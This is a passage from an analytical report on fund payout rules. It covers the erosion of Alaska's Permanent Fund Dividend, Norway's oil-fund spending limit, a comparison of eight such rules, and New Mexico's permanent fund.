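| 2019 | 2020 | 1,606 | 0 | over 2,500 | 36.7% |
| 2020 | 2021 | 992 | 0 | over 2,600 | 22.0% |
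| 2021 | 2022 | 1,114 | 0 | over 2,600 | 24.1% |
| 2022 | 2023 | 3,284 | 662 | over 2,800 | 50.0% |
| 2023 | 2024 | 1,312 | 0 | over 3,000 | 25.0% |
| 2024 | 2025 | 1,702 | 298 | about 3,600 | 25.0% |
| 2025 | 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | about 3,800 | about 18% |
| 2026 | 2027 | 1,200 | 200 | over 3,300 | about 17% |

The formula column is less exact than the others. Brad Keithley, who runs a group that campaigns for the dividend, knew of no official source that regularly publishes what the formula would have paid, and calculated about $3,644 for 2024 (*Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week*). The 2016 figure follows from the appropriation that Walker vetoed. The 2017 figure comes from Anchorage Daily News' *How much would your PFD have been if Alaska weren't broke* (2017), and the 2025 figure comes from Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (2025).

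The figures marked "over" are minimums, and the true figures may be much higher. They rely on a later calculation in Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, that the formula would have paid out at least $190 million more each year than half of the draw. Each minimum is half of that year's draw plus $190 million, divided by the number of recipients, minus $100 for costs. The minimum for 2022 is below the $3,284 that residents received, but this does not show that they received the full formula amount.

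The 2025 share of the draw is based on the expected cost of $685.3 million that Brooks (2025) reported in *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*. For 2026, budget records from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division (2026) show $674 million. This figure probably leaves out the energy relief, because it would pay $1,200 to only about 562,000 people, and more than 620,000 usually qualify.

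Residents' share of the draw has fallen by more than half since the 2018 dividend. The draw grew from $2.7 billion to $4.0 billion over the same period, but residents did not share in that growth, while the part left for public services roughly doubled, from $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Senate committee drops proposed 2025 PFD to $1,000 per recipient* (2025) reported that the $1,000 dividend proposed by the state Senate's finance committee would be the lowest ever after inflation.

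### Whether election years pay more

Alaska elects its legislators in even-numbered years, and Brooks reports that since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years. The record partly supports this. The payments in 2022 and 2024 were each higher than those in the years before and after, and the 2026 payment was higher than the 2025 payment. But 2020 was also an election year, and that year's payment of $992 was the lowest of the period.

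From 2016 to 2026, residents received an average of $1,633 in election years and $1,226 in other years. From 1984 to 2015, when the formula set the amount, the average was $1,180 in election years and $1,177 in other years.

Most of the recent gap comes from 2022, when oil prices were also high. Excluding that year lowers the election-year average to $1,303, and excluding the energy relief payments as well lowers it to $1,204, slightly below the average for other years. The dividend's share of the draw was 25 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, so legislators were no more generous with the ordinary dividend in the election year.

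All three energy relief payments since 2016 arrived in the autumn of an election year, and the 2026 relief accounted for the entire increase in the payment over 2025. This looks like better evidence of electioneering than the dividends themselves, though the money for the 2024 relief came from the previous year's budget. There have been only six election-year payments since the formula lapsed, so high oil prices in one year can account for most of an apparent pattern.

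### The case against the cuts

Critics of the cuts regard the dividend as the residents' own money. KTOO's *How Alaska decided to give its oil wealth to everyone* (2017) quotes Clem Tillion, one of the former legislators who sued in 2016: "You're taking money away from some widow in Emmonak", a village in western Alaska. In answers published by the Alaska Watchman (2026), several candidates in the 2026 race for governor described the dividend as a promise, and one said the 2016 cut "broke trust".

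Keithley calls the dividend cuts a tax and quotes the University of Alaska economist Matthew Berman, who described them as "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A regressive tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. In 2025 each resident received about $2,800 less than the formula amount, so a couple with two children received $11,200 less. That is 28 per cent of an income of $40,000, but under 3 per cent of $400,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would normally take a larger share from the richer family. It could also apply to people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere, who receive no dividend and so lose nothing when the state cuts it.

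Legally, the money does not belong to residents until the legislature appropriates it, so "taking" is a moral description, not a legal one. Who bears the cost depends more on what the state does with the money than on that word. A poor family loses less overall if the state spends the money on its children's school than if the state uses it to avoid taxing the rich.

State senator Robert Myers has a different argument, reported in *Fiscal Policy* (Johnston, 2026), a summary of a public forum held that April. In most oil-producing states, private landowners receive royalties and spend them locally. In Alaska the state owns the minerals under its land, and the dividend is the only part of the royalties that reaches individuals. Myers cited a study of natural gas in which private royalties in Pennsylvania produced more than twice as much economic activity per dollar as public ones in Britain.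 That comparison is suggestive at best, because the two places differ in many other ways and Pennsylvania's royalties go to landowners rather than to everyone equally, as Alaska's dividend does.

### The case against the dividend

Carolyn Hall, a state representative, told the same forum that the dividend "asphyxiates" public services. The fiscal 2026 operating budget had $685 million for dividends, while the capital budget, which pays for construction and major repairs, had $180 million. The state had put off $2.4 billion of maintenance, most of it on university buildings. Hall proposed pausing the dividend until the state could afford it, and pointed out that the constitution requires the state to provide public education but does not require a dividend.

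Paying the full formula amount of $3,800 to 625,000 people would have cost about $2.4 billion in 2025, leaving $1.4 billion of that year's draw for services instead of $3.1 billion. The fund pays for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations in an ordinary year, according to Brooks, and oil revenue pays for only about a third. The Legislative Finance Division estimated that a formula dividend of $3,688 would produce a deficit of more than $1.2 billion, while a dividend of about $1,535 would allow a balanced budget, as reported in the Juneau Empire's *Balanced state budget next year can include a $1,535 PFD*.

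These figures assume existing taxes. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so legislators could fund larger dividends with new taxes. Representative Will Stapp, the only speaker at the forum who defended the dividend's current role, admitted that none of the colleagues who publicly called for the full amount had publicly supported taxes to fund it. Stapp had voted to reduce the proposed 2026 dividend to $1,500 and received abusive messages for it.

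Stapp's defence of the dividend resembles Jensen's argument about free cash flow. Legislators have to justify every dollar they spend on a state programme when that dollar could have gone to voters. Stapp argued that nothing would discipline them without the dividend.

The state's history only partly supports this. Hall read out a passage from Dave Rose's *Saving for the Future*, which recounts that legislators in the 1990s let roads, schools and university buildings decay so that nobody could accuse them of raiding the "dividend fund". The dividend apparently restrained spending, including useful spending. When oil prices fell in the 2010s, the formula dividend did not stop legislators from running large deficits, because they could cover them from other savings.

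Neither side can easily show voters what they get in exchange. Stapp described a constituent who asked why the local elementary school was closing if the legislature had taken the dividend to pay for education.

### Evidence on poverty

Hall opposed the current dividend but acknowledged that it helps poor residents, citing research that it reduces poverty in Alaska by roughly 20 per cent. If this means a fifth fewer poor people, a village that would have 50 residents below the poverty line without the dividend has 40 with it. Johnston gives the figure without naming the study or the size of the dividend it measured, so the figure is only a rough guide to the dividend's effect today.

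The dividend's effect on poverty depends heavily on its size. A family of four received $4,000 in 2025 and would have received about $15,200 under the formula. An estimate from years of larger dividends would overstate how many people the current payment lifts out of poverty. Such estimates may also come from adding the dividend to each family's income and counting how many cross the poverty line, which would miss any effect on how much people work or on local prices.

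Hall also called the dividend a lifeline in rural communities and said ordinary welfare programmes cannot replace it. Bohrer reports that rural residents spend it on heating oil and the snowmachines they need for hunting and trapping. In Fairbanks, a single mother of two told Bohrer that most of her family's $3,000 would pay a $2,600 heating bill that had come earlier than expected. She lived comfortably and would have managed without the dividend, though a poorer household might not. She still wished legislators would find a steadier way to set the amount.

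### The governor's amendment

In January 2026 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed writing the dividend into the constitution. According to a summary in the Alaska Division of Elections' *Fiscal Note* (2026), the amendment would have capped annual withdrawals at 5 per cent of the fund's average value and guaranteed residents half of the authorised amount without legislative approval. This would have removed the need for an appropriation, the requirement that defeated the 2016 lawsuit. The amendment would also have merged the earnings reserve into the principal.

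Half of the draw for fiscal year 2027 is about $2.0 billion, or $3,200 for each of 625,000 people. *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* (Alaska Governor's Office, 2026) estimated dividends of $3,600 a year from 2028, presumably because the office expected the fund to grow. The plan included a seasonal sales tax and a temporary increase in the minimum oil production tax, which together would raise about $861 million a year. Paying out half of the draw would cost $1.3 billion more than the legislature appropriated for 2026 dividends, so the taxes would have covered about two-thirds of the difference. The dividend would also have continued after the sales tax ended in 2034.

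Dunleavy had proposed a similar equal split in 2021, without success. The 2026 version went to the Senate finance committee on 23 January, and the record for the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23* (2026) lists no further action. Bills that had not passed died when the session ended in May.

A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers before it goes to voters. Larry Persily, a journalist who has long followed the state's finances, said at the April forum that this is so difficult because legislators who want a guaranteed dividend block any change to the fund's accounts that leaves it out, while those who oppose the guarantee block any change that includes it.

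### Walker's buyout

Former governor Walker, running again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend in exchange for a final payment of $10,000. The state would ask the next year's dividend applicants whether they accepted. If most did, Walker would send the legislature a bill to end the programme (Wrangell Sentinel, *Walker's $10K final PFD a plausible political proposal*).

Walker and Hoffbeck (2026), in *A PFD proposal, not a mandate*, put the proposal's cost at about 7.5 per cent of the fund, or $6.5 billion. They argued that investment returns could soon replace the money, and that the state could then spend every later draw on schools, roads and other services. At a 5 per cent draw, a fund $6.5 billion smaller would eventually provide about $325 million less each year. The state would save the $674 million it now pays in dividends, so its net gain would be roughly $350 million a year.

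A resident who invested the $10,000 at 5 per cent would earn $500 a year, half of the 2025 dividend. The $10,000 is also less than three years of dividends at the formula amount. But a resident who expects legislators to keep cutting the dividend might sensibly take the money.

Children born later and people who move to Alaska later would have the most to lose, because they would get nothing, and they would have no say. Someone who took the $10,000 could leave the state the next year. The Wrangell Sentinel raised this objection about leaving in an editorial and argued that the $6.5 billion would be better spent on public needs. Walker did not win the election.

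### The governor-elect's plans

Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, wants to keep the dividend but replace the formula with a share of the yearly draw. This would make payments steadier, because the draw depends on the fund's average value rather than its realised profits. Kreiss-Tomkins suggested starting the discussion at $1,000 to $2,000 each. For 625,000 people, that would cost between $625 million and $1.25 billion, or about 16 to 31 per cent of the current draw. Residents would probably receive more than in 2026 but much less than under Dunleavy's equal split.

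If the new formula is an ordinary law, legislators could ignore it as they have ignored the old one. Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider agreement that also restructures the fund and raises new revenue, Keithley reports. In 2022, a House committee took up a version of an earlier Kreiss-Tomkins amendment that would have required the legislature to pay dividends under a formula set in law. This would have protected residents from dividend cuts in the yearly budget, but a later legislature could still have lowered the dividend by passing a new formula.

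He also wants a constitutional limit on withdrawals from the fund. The fund's trustees support merging its two accounts, because the state can draw only from the earnings reserve and could run short if it emptied. Keithley objects that a merger would let the state spend what is now protected principal when earnings fall short. The risk of that depends on the draw rate. Myers told the April forum that, according to the fund's consultant, a 5 per cent draw would have exceeded the fund's earnings after inflation in 14 of 30 five-year periods, and a 4.5 per cent draw in 11. Hall and Stapp, who disagree about the dividend, both favoured merging the accounts and lowering the rate.

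Keithley would accept a merger only if the same amendment guaranteed residents half of the draw and tightened the limit on state spending. Half of the draw would still average about 29 per cent less than the formula dividend from fiscal year 2028 to 2036. In 2021, Kreiss-Tomkins helped lead a bipartisan group of legislators that recommended working towards the same equal split as part of a package with new revenue and a revised spending limit.

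## Norway's limit on spending from its oil fund

Norway also keeps its oil wealth in a public fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, but its rule caps how much today's politicians may spend from it. The money goes into the state budget, where it pays for services and keeps taxes lower, and citizens receive no direct payments from the fund. The rule protects future Norwegians, who have no vote on this year's budget.

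Under the guideline, spending should, over time, match the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation). The current estimate is 3 per cent a year. The fund was worth 21,258 billion kroner at the start of 2026, which put the ceiling at about 638 billion.

### A ceiling that allowed more spending

In 1983, a Norwegian government committee refused to rely on such a fund because it doubted that politicians could leave the money alone, according to Skjæveland (2026) in *Handlingsregelen 25 år*, a paper that the finance ministry published on the rule's 25th anniversary. Parliament created the fund in 1990. In the early 1990s the ministry forecast that no money would ever reach it. Skjæveland suspects that this helped the people drafting the law work in peace, because nobody was yet competing for the money. They required the fund to invest only abroad, so that it could not become a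 second state budget for projects rejected from the regular one.

Money began to flow into the fund in the late 1990s, and by 2000 there was strong pressure to spend it. Skjæveland led the working group that developed the guideline, though he credits its main mechanism to Øystein Olsen, who then ran the ministry's economics department. Unusually, officials had to persuade politicians that it was safe to spend more. Ministers remembered the crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s, when unemployment tripled and the three largest banks failed.

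The government published the guideline in a white paper on 29 March 2001. The ministry had first called it a "chalk line", but dropped the name because chalk is too easy to rub out. The expected real return was then 4 per cent, and the state was already spending about 4 per cent of the fund. Politicians could therefore accept the ceiling without cutting spending, and could expect to spend more as the fund grew.

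### What the limit measures

The guideline is not legally binding, so nobody can go to court over a budget that exceeds it. A majority in the Storting, Norway's parliament, could also abandon it. But the law forbids the state to borrow for budget spending while the fund holds money. Without that ban, a government could report withdrawing only 600 billion kroner while borrowing another 100 billion, which would reduce the state's net wealth as much as withdrawing 700 billion.

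The finance ministry measures spending by the structural non-oil deficit, which is the budget deficit without petroleum revenue, adjusted for the business cycle and other temporary effects. It does not use the amount withdrawn from the fund. The table shows the calculation for 2026 from the ministry's revised budget from May, *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (Finansdepartementet, 2026).

| Item | Billion kroner |
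|---|---|
| Transfer from the fund | 466.4 |
| Interest and central bank income above trend | 14.8 |
| Special accounting items | 87.1 |
| Taxes and unemployment benefits, difference from trend | 10.7 |
| **Structural non-oil deficit** | **579.0** |

The largest adjustment comes from a change in how employers hand over the tax they deduct from wages, which brought two payments into January 2026. If the government treated that windfall as ordinary income, it could start new programmes without withdrawing more from the fund, but those programmes would still need money in 2027, when the windfall would be gone. In a recession, tax revenue falls and the state withdraws more, but the adjustment for lost revenue keeps this from raising the structural deficit, so the guideline does not force the government to cut services.

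From 2027, the ministry will close a gap in this measure by counting a tax cut when taxpayers begin to owe less. Until now it has counted the cut when the state receives less money, which can be a year later. Companies pay most of their tax the following year, so a 10 billion kroner cut in company tax would have added almost nothing to measured spending in its first year. Under the new method, the cut will count in full that year.

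### The cut from 4 to 3 per cent

In 2017 the government lowered its estimate of the real return from 4 to 3 per cent, starting with the 2018 budget. The fund held 8,484 billion kroner at the end of 2017, so the ceiling fell from about 339 billion to 255 billion. Siv Jensen of the right-wing Progress Party was finance minister at the time. Skjæveland cites this as evidence that the rule has support from left to right. As further evidence, Skjæveland recounts that when Kristin Halvorsen of the Socialist Left Party became finance minister, she told the ministry's top official that she could not promise to love the rule but promised to follow it.

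The lower ceiling required little immediate sacrifice. In nearly all the budgets of the past ten years, governments have proposed spending between 2.5 and 2.8 per cent of the fund. But an error in the estimated return could greatly affect future Norwegians. If the fund earns 3 per cent after inflation and the state spends 4 per cent, the fund loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in 30 years, not counting new oil money.

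### The record

Spending exceeded 4 per cent of the fund for several years in the early 2000s, after share prices fell, and again in 2009 during the financial crisis. The table covers the years since 2019. Its percentages of the fund are calculated from the ministry's figures, and its 2026 figures are estimates from May. The mainland economy excludes oil and gas production.

| Year | Fund at start of year (billion kroner) | Spending (billion kroner) | Share of fund | Share of mainland economy |
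|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8,243 | 232.7 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 2020 | 10,086 | 361.7 | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| 2021 | 10,907 | 343.5 | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| 2022 | 12,355 | 324.7 | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| 2023 | 12,413 | 359.3 | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| 2024 | 15,761 | 412.3 | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| 2025 | 19,735 | 510.6 | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 2026 | 21,258 | 579.0 | 2.7% | 12.6% |

Since the ceiling fell to 3 per cent, spending has exceeded it only in the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. The guideline allowed this because it lets the government spend more in a downturn if it spends less in good years.

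The 2027 budget is also below the limit. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 per cent of the fund. The finance minister was Jens Stoltenberg, who had been prime minister when the guideline was introduced. In November the governing Labour Party and its partners in parliament agreed to add 7.4 billion, in a deal that included more money for hospitals, cheaper diesel and cheaper public transport, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). This raises the total to about 616 billion, but the share of the fund by only 0.03 percentage points. The limit would be roughly 675 billion, so the parties could have added several times as much and still complied.

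### Why compliance is a weak test

Spending was a slightly smaller share of the fund in 2026 than in 2019. In kroner it was two and a half times as high, and it had grown from 7.2 to 12.6 per cent of the mainland economy. Its share of the fund barely changed because the fund had grown about as fast.

The state has come to depend heavily on money from the fund. According to the Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, the budget as first proposed drew 579.4 billion kroner, or 2.8 per cent of the fund, covering 26.8 per cent of state spending, up from 21.5 per cent two years earlier. When the rule began in 2001, the fund held about 387 billion kroner, and 4 per cent of that was 15 billion.

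The percentage can also fall without any spending restraint if the fund is larger than expected. Parliament adopted a 2026 budget that spent 584 billion kroner, or 2.8 per cent of the fund's expected value. In May the government reported 2.7 per cent. It had cut spending by 5 billion, but the fund had also started the year almost 800 billion larger than expected. Even without the cut, the figure would have rounded to 2.7 per cent.

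In 2025 a large increase in spending hardly changed the percentage of the fund being spent. The government first proposed spending 460 billion kroner, or 2.5 per cent of the fund. After parliament greatly increased military support for Ukraine, the final figure was about 511 billion, or 2.6 per cent. Spending grew by 4.1 per cent after inflation, instead of the planned 1.0 per cent. The case for helping Ukraine was strong, but the ceiling would have allowed the same increase for a much worse purpose.

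Exchange rates also affect the ceiling, because the fund owns foreign assets and the ministry values them in kroner. In early May 2026 the fund was worth about 300 billion kroner less than at the start of the year because the krone had strengthened, even though the fund's value in foreign currency had risen. A weaker krone would have raised the ceiling without raising the assets' value in foreign currency.

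Skjæveland answers that Norway becomes richer when the fund rises and poorer when it falls, so spending should follow. This is a reasonable defence of the higher spending, but Norway has mostly had to apply the principle to gains. The fund is now nearly three times as large as the ministry predicted in 2001. Even the financial crisis was a fairly mild test, because new oil money and a weaker krone cushioned the fund when share prices around the world fell by about 40 per cent. From 2000 to 2009 the yearly inflow averaged more than 20 per cent of the fund's value, compared with around 5 per cent in the 2020s.

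### What happens when the fund falls

With a fund of 20,000 billion kroner, the ceiling is 600 billion. If falling markets reduce the fund by 20 per cent, to 16,000 billion, the ceiling drops to 480 billion. The difference, 120 billion, is more than 5 per cent of what the state spends in a year.

Under the guideline, the government should adjust spending gradually after a large change. Finansdepartementet estimates that, since 2000, governments have given about equal weight to the previous year's spending and the long-run limit. The table applies that pattern to two governments in the example, one that was spending the full 3 per cent before the fall and one that was spending 2.7 per cent. It assumes the fund stays at 16,000 billion. Amounts are in billions of kroner.

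| Year after the fall | Spending, from 3% | Cut that year | Spending, from 2.7% | Cut that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | – | 540 | – |
| 1 | 540 | 60 | 510 | 30 |
| 2 | 510 | 30 | 495 | 15 |
| 3 | 495 | 15 | 487.5 | 7.5 |

The more cautious government needs to cut only half as much. The ministry therefore recommends spending about 2.7 per cent of the fund in normal times. It expects crises and slow adjustment to add about 0.3 percentage points, bringing the long-run average to 3 per cent. The original 2026 budget spent slightly more than 2.7 per cent, although the ministry saw no need to stimulate the economy.

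The government that started at 3 per cent would still be spending about 3.4 per cent of the fund a year after the fall. It could fairly claim to be following the guideline, which sets no deadline for getting back to 3 per cent. A government that did not want to make cuts could make the same claim for quite a long time.

The ministry has also modelled a fall in share prices like the one in the financial crisis, starting from a fund of 21,500 billion kroner. A government that kept strictly to 3 per cent would have to cut more than 170 billion in the first year. If it adjusted at the usual speed, it would cut nearly 90 billion, almost as much as the whole national education budget. If it took close to ten years to adjust, the first cut would be about 30 billion.

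Slow adjustment protects people who use public services now but leaves somewhat less for those who come later. In a second scenario, share prices behave as they did after the 1973 oil crisis, when American shares took 11 years to recover their inflation-adjusted value. With the slowest adjustment, the government spends about 180 billion kroner more over the 11 years than it would at the usual speed. The ministry's assumptions are also fairly optimistic, since bonds keep up with inflation.

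### Attempts to get around the rule

Skjæveland thinks politicians have respected the limit, but he describes many attempts to keep particular spending outside it. Some wanted to exempt money spent abroad, because it does not push up demand in Norway, and others wanted to exempt public investment. Others tried to record spending as loans, which do not count towards the deficit. The best-known cases involved the cost of a lost frigate and of new government offices in Oslo.

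Another approach is to take the money before it reaches the fund. Oil companies have asked for the carbon tax they pay to go into a special fund for their own climate projects. Others have proposed selling gas to Europe at a discount. Skjæveland accepts that many of these causes are good, but argues that they should compete with everything else in the budget, because exempting one makes it hard to refuse the next.

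A more recent example is the 2026 budget deal. *Uttalelse 2026* (2026), the yearly statement of Norway's fiscal advisory committee (Rådgivende utvalg for finanspolitiske analyser), found that the parties had added 9.6 billion kroner of spending to the government's proposal. They covered more than 5 billion of it with one-off revenues, including 3.3 billion from a legal settlement over military helicopters. They also released money that public bodies, including the state export credit agency, had set aside for losses that never occurred.

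The committee said this went against the intention of the rule and good budget practice. It said the export agency's money belonged in the 2025 accounts, and that the parties seemed to have moved it to "grease" the deal. The settlement is a one-time payment, but much of the spending will probably continue, so the 2027 budget was harder to draw up.

Without the one-off revenues, spending would have been only about 0.02 percentage points higher as a share of the fund, still well below the 3 per cent ceiling. The parties could therefore have drawn the money openly. They apparently wanted to keep the reported increase in oil spending small, which suggests that voters or markets pay attention to that figure as well as to the ceiling.

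### Proposed changes

The committee wants a thorough review of how Norway applies the rule. It says that spending less than 3 per cent in normal times may be sensible, but that nobody has properly compared this practice with the alternatives. One alternative would give more weight to the fund's cash flows than to its market value.

The committee did not propose a formula, but the effect of one can be roughly estimated from the ministry's figures. The fund's interest and dividends came to 403 billion kroner in 2024, and the ministry expects 428 billion in 2026, an increase of 6 per cent. The fund's value at the start of the year rose by 35 per cent over the same period. A limit based on this income would therefore have been much steadier than one based on the fund's value, but also much stricter, because spending in 2026 was about 150 billion more than the expected income.

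But as with American trusts, income depends on which investments the managers choose. A government that wanted to spend more could press the fund to buy assets that pay out more cash, even if they earned less overall.

Skjæveland opposes cutting the link between the fund's value and what the state may spend. Without that link, he argues, politicians would find it harder to resist demands for more money when markets or oil prices rise. He also values simplicity. Supporters can explain the present rule by comparing the fund to a forest in which the state fells only as much as grows each year. Two former finance ministers, one from Labour and one from the Conservatives, gave similar advice to an official inquiry in 2014, warning that an overly complicated rule might lose its influence.

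Skjæveland helped write the rule he defends, though the paper gives his own views and not those of the Ministry of Finance. The ministry has been a little more open to change. It wrote in the 2026 budget that it might be useful to study other ways of applying the guideline, especially when the fund's value changes a lot.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that reviews its members' economies, would keep the rule. Its 2026 survey of Norway, by Blöchliger, recommends adding a multi-year spending plan to strengthen budget discipline. This would help with a weakness that the cash-flow proposal does not directly address. If parliament had set a path for total spending in advance, the extra 50 billion kroner in 2025 would have clearly departed from it, whatever the fund was worth. Parliament would probably have approved the help for Ukraine anyway, but it would have had to acknowledge that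 it was making an exception.

According to Skjæveland, the International Monetary Fund tells other countries to "look to Norway" on managing oil revenue. He points out that this praise applies to the years since 2001 and Norway handled its first three decades of oil much less well.

The ceiling will probably be harder to keep in the coming years. The advisory committee reports official projections that the fund will soon stop growing relative to the mainland economy, while an ageing population will need more pensions and care. From 2011 to 2019, the government had room for about 15 billion kroner a year in new spending, after covering pensions, other costs of an ageing population and defence. For 2025 to 2033, the ministry's long-term projections leave room for about 3 billion a year.

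## How the rules were weakened and what made some of them last

The table compares eight rules. Seven push money out to beneficiaries, while Norway's limits how much politicians may take.

| Rule | Base | Form of payment | Enforcer | Who can amend it | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REIT minimum (US, 1960) | Taxable income without capital gains | Cash, or largely new shares | The IRS, which can tax the company like any other | Congress; the IRS sets the cash minimum | Rate rose from 90 to 95 per cent and came back; cash can be as little as 20 per cent of a dividend |
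| Mandatory dividend (Brazil, 1976) | Adjusted net profit | Cash, sometimes as "interest on equity" | Shareholders and the securities regulator | Congress; shareholders, through the bylaws | Still in force in 2024, but looser for new listings and small companies |
| Tax on undistributed profits (US, 1936) | Retained income | Dividends | Federal tax authority | Congress | Congress cut it to almost nothing in 1938 and let it expire after 1939 |
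| Income trust | Interest, dividends and rent | Cash | The beneficiary, in court | State legislatures; trustees, where the law lets them convert | Most American states let trustees adjust the income or replace it with a percentage of value |
| Limit on accumulating income (England, 1800) | Trust income after a permitted period | Income, to whoever is next entitled | Courts | Parliament | Parliament abolished it for most new trusts from 2010 |
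| Foundation payout (US, 1969) | Market value of investments | Grants and the cost of charitable work | The IRS, through penalty taxes | Congress | Fell from all income or 6 per cent of assets, whichever was higher, to 5 per cent of assets |
| Alaska dividend (1982) | Fund income over five years | Cash | Nobody, since a 2017 court ruling | The legislature, which can also ignore it each year | Residents have received less than half the formula amount in most years since 2016 |
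| Spending limit (Norway, 2001) | Market value of the oil fund | Money for the state budget | Nobody with legal power | A majority in parliament | Ceiling fell from 4 to 3 per cent; spending has exceeded 3 per cent only in 2020 and 2021 since then |

### Routes of erosion

Erosion here means any change or practice that leaves beneficiaries with less than the original rule would give them. The reasons for it are often respectable. For example, Congress lowered the payout rate for foundations after inflation had reduced the value of their capital, and the IRS let REITs pay more of their dividends in shares when landlords were struggling to borrow.

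| Route | Case | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining the base | Foundations: from 1982 only asset value counted, even if income was higher | Congress |
| Redefining the base | Trusts: a percentage of value can replace a higher income | State legislatures, then trustees |
| Redefining the base | REITs: larger management fees reduce taxable income | Managers |
| Paying in something other than cash | REITs: new shares can make up 80 per cent of a dividend | The IRS, then managers |
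| Using exceptions | Brazil: a company can skip a dividend that it says it cannot afford | Managers |
| Using exceptions | Norway: parties used one-off revenue to pay for lasting spending | Parliament |
| Declining to fund the payment | Alaska: the budget provides less than the formula requires | The governor in 2016, legislators since |
| Changing the rate | Foundations: 6 per cent of assets became 5 | Congress |
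| Changing the rate | Undistributed profits: the top rate fell from 27 per cent to a penalty of 2.5 points | Congress |
| Moving to another legal form | Foundations: money goes into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout | Foundations |
| Moving to another legal form | Trusts: assets go into a new trust with different terms | Trustees |

Parliament repealed most of England's limit, so it fits none of these routes. The cut in the REIT rate from 95 to 90 per cent is left out because it only reversed an earlier increase.

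Rate cuts have often cost beneficiaries less than other changes have. Cutting the foundation rate from 6 to 5 per cent lowered that part of the requirement by a sixth. A REIT that makes full use of the share option cuts its cash payment by four-fifths, though its shareholders get shares. In 2025 Alaskans received about 74 per cent less than the formula amount, a cut that required no change to the formula. The tax on undistributed profits is the exception, because the rate cut alone left it with little force.

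Few of these cases involved lawbreaking. A legislature or an agency usually created a legal way around the payout rules, and managers or trustees then used it. A beneficiary who looked only for violations would have missed most of the losses.

### Why some rules lasted

Automatic penalties seem to make managers comply. A foundation that withholds money can owe more in tax than it kept, and the typical foundation pays out slightly more than 5 per cent. But a penalty doesn't stop legislators from weakening the rule itself. The tax on undistributed profits also applied automatically, and Congress greatly weakened it within two years. Norway's limit has no penalty, yet politicians have mostly respected it for 25 years.

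A beneficiary's right to sue has a similar weakness. An income beneficiary can force trustees to pay what the trust deed requires, but in the Heller case the New York legislature had already given trustees the power to convert the trust. Alaska's plaintiffs took their case to the state's highest court and lost. The foundation rule has lasted since 1969 even though charities cannot sue a foundation for a missed payment. Suing helps most when the law protects the entitlement itself, as in New York, which forbids trustees to use a new trust to cut someone's current right to income.

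Alaska gives the clearest evidence that constitutional protection matters. The state's constitution bars legislators from spending the fund's principal but not its income, and they have not spent the principal but have cut the dividend heavily. However, the foundation and REIT rules have lasted for decades as ordinary statutes, and Norway's guideline is not legally binding.

Organised support has not been enough to protect Alaska's dividend, which has more than 600,000 recipients, a campaign group and many politicians who promise to restore it. Its opponents are organised too, because schools and other public services compete for the same money. Business groups campaigned successfully against the tax on undistributed profits, and no comparable group seems to have fought for the shareholders who gained from it.

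The explanation that fits most cases is that rules lasted when they cost the payer little. Most REITs were already paying more than the minimum. Norway's politicians could accept the 2001 ceiling without cutting spending, and a Brazilian company can arrange its shares so that it promises almost nothing. Alaska's dividend became much harder to afford when oil prices fell, and legislators then abandoned the formula. A rule that costs the payer little, however, may also add little to what beneficiaries would have received anyway.

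The foundation rule is the main difficulty for this explanation, because it was expensive in the 1970s and Congress weakened it but kept it. However, foundations bore the cost, while Congress had the power to amend the rule. In Alaska, the legislature has that power and also wants the money. A payout rule seems safest when the people who can change it don't want the money for something else. Norway fits only partly. Its parliament could vote to spend more at any time, but the fund's growth has made restraint fairly easy.

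### Endowments in Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming

Three other American states have large permanent funds that receive oil, gas or other mineral revenue. Angela Rodell, the former head of Alaska's fund, pointed out at the forum summarised by Johnston that none of the three pays residents directly. The money supports schools or the state budget, which benefits legislators by reducing the need for taxes. If legislators' interests matter as much as the earlier cases suggest, these payouts should be more secure than Alaska's dividend.

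New Mexico's experience supports this. Its Land Grant Permanent Fund was worth $40 billion in mid-2026, according to the New Mexico State Investment Council's *Investing in New Mexico* (2026). The state constitution requires the fund to distribute 5 per cent of its average value over five years to 21 public beneficiaries, mainly schools. In 2022 voters added another 1.25 per cent of the schools' portion. The New Mexico Legislative Council Service's *Summary of and Arguments For & Against the Constitutional Amendments* (2022) sets out the terms:

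- Early childhood education gets 60 per cent of the extra money and public schools get 40 per cent.
- The extra payment stops if the fund's five-year average value falls below $17 billion.
- Legislators can suspend the extra payment, but only if three-fifths of the members of each house agree.

The United States Congress also had to consent, because it had created the trust in the laws that made New Mexico a state. Both chambers passed the necessary bill that December, The Journal reported.

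The increase had organised supporters. New Mexico Voices for Children, an advocacy group, proposed using the fund for early education in 2011 and tried every year until legislators agreed, according to Zaentz Navigator's *NM Land Grant Permanent Fund*. About 70 per cent of voters approved the amendment. A state court had also helped supporters by ruling that New Mexico was failing to educate at-risk students adequately. New Mexico's constitution is also fairly easy to amend, because a majority of the members of each house can put most amendments to voters, whereas Alaska requires two-thirds.

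Payments to public schools rose from $886 million in fiscal year 2023 to $1,320 million in 2026, according to figures in Clark's *General Updates on New Mexico's Permanent Funds and Other Investments* (2025). The 2022 amendment accounted for only $120 million of the $434 million increase. Most of the rest came from growth in the fund.

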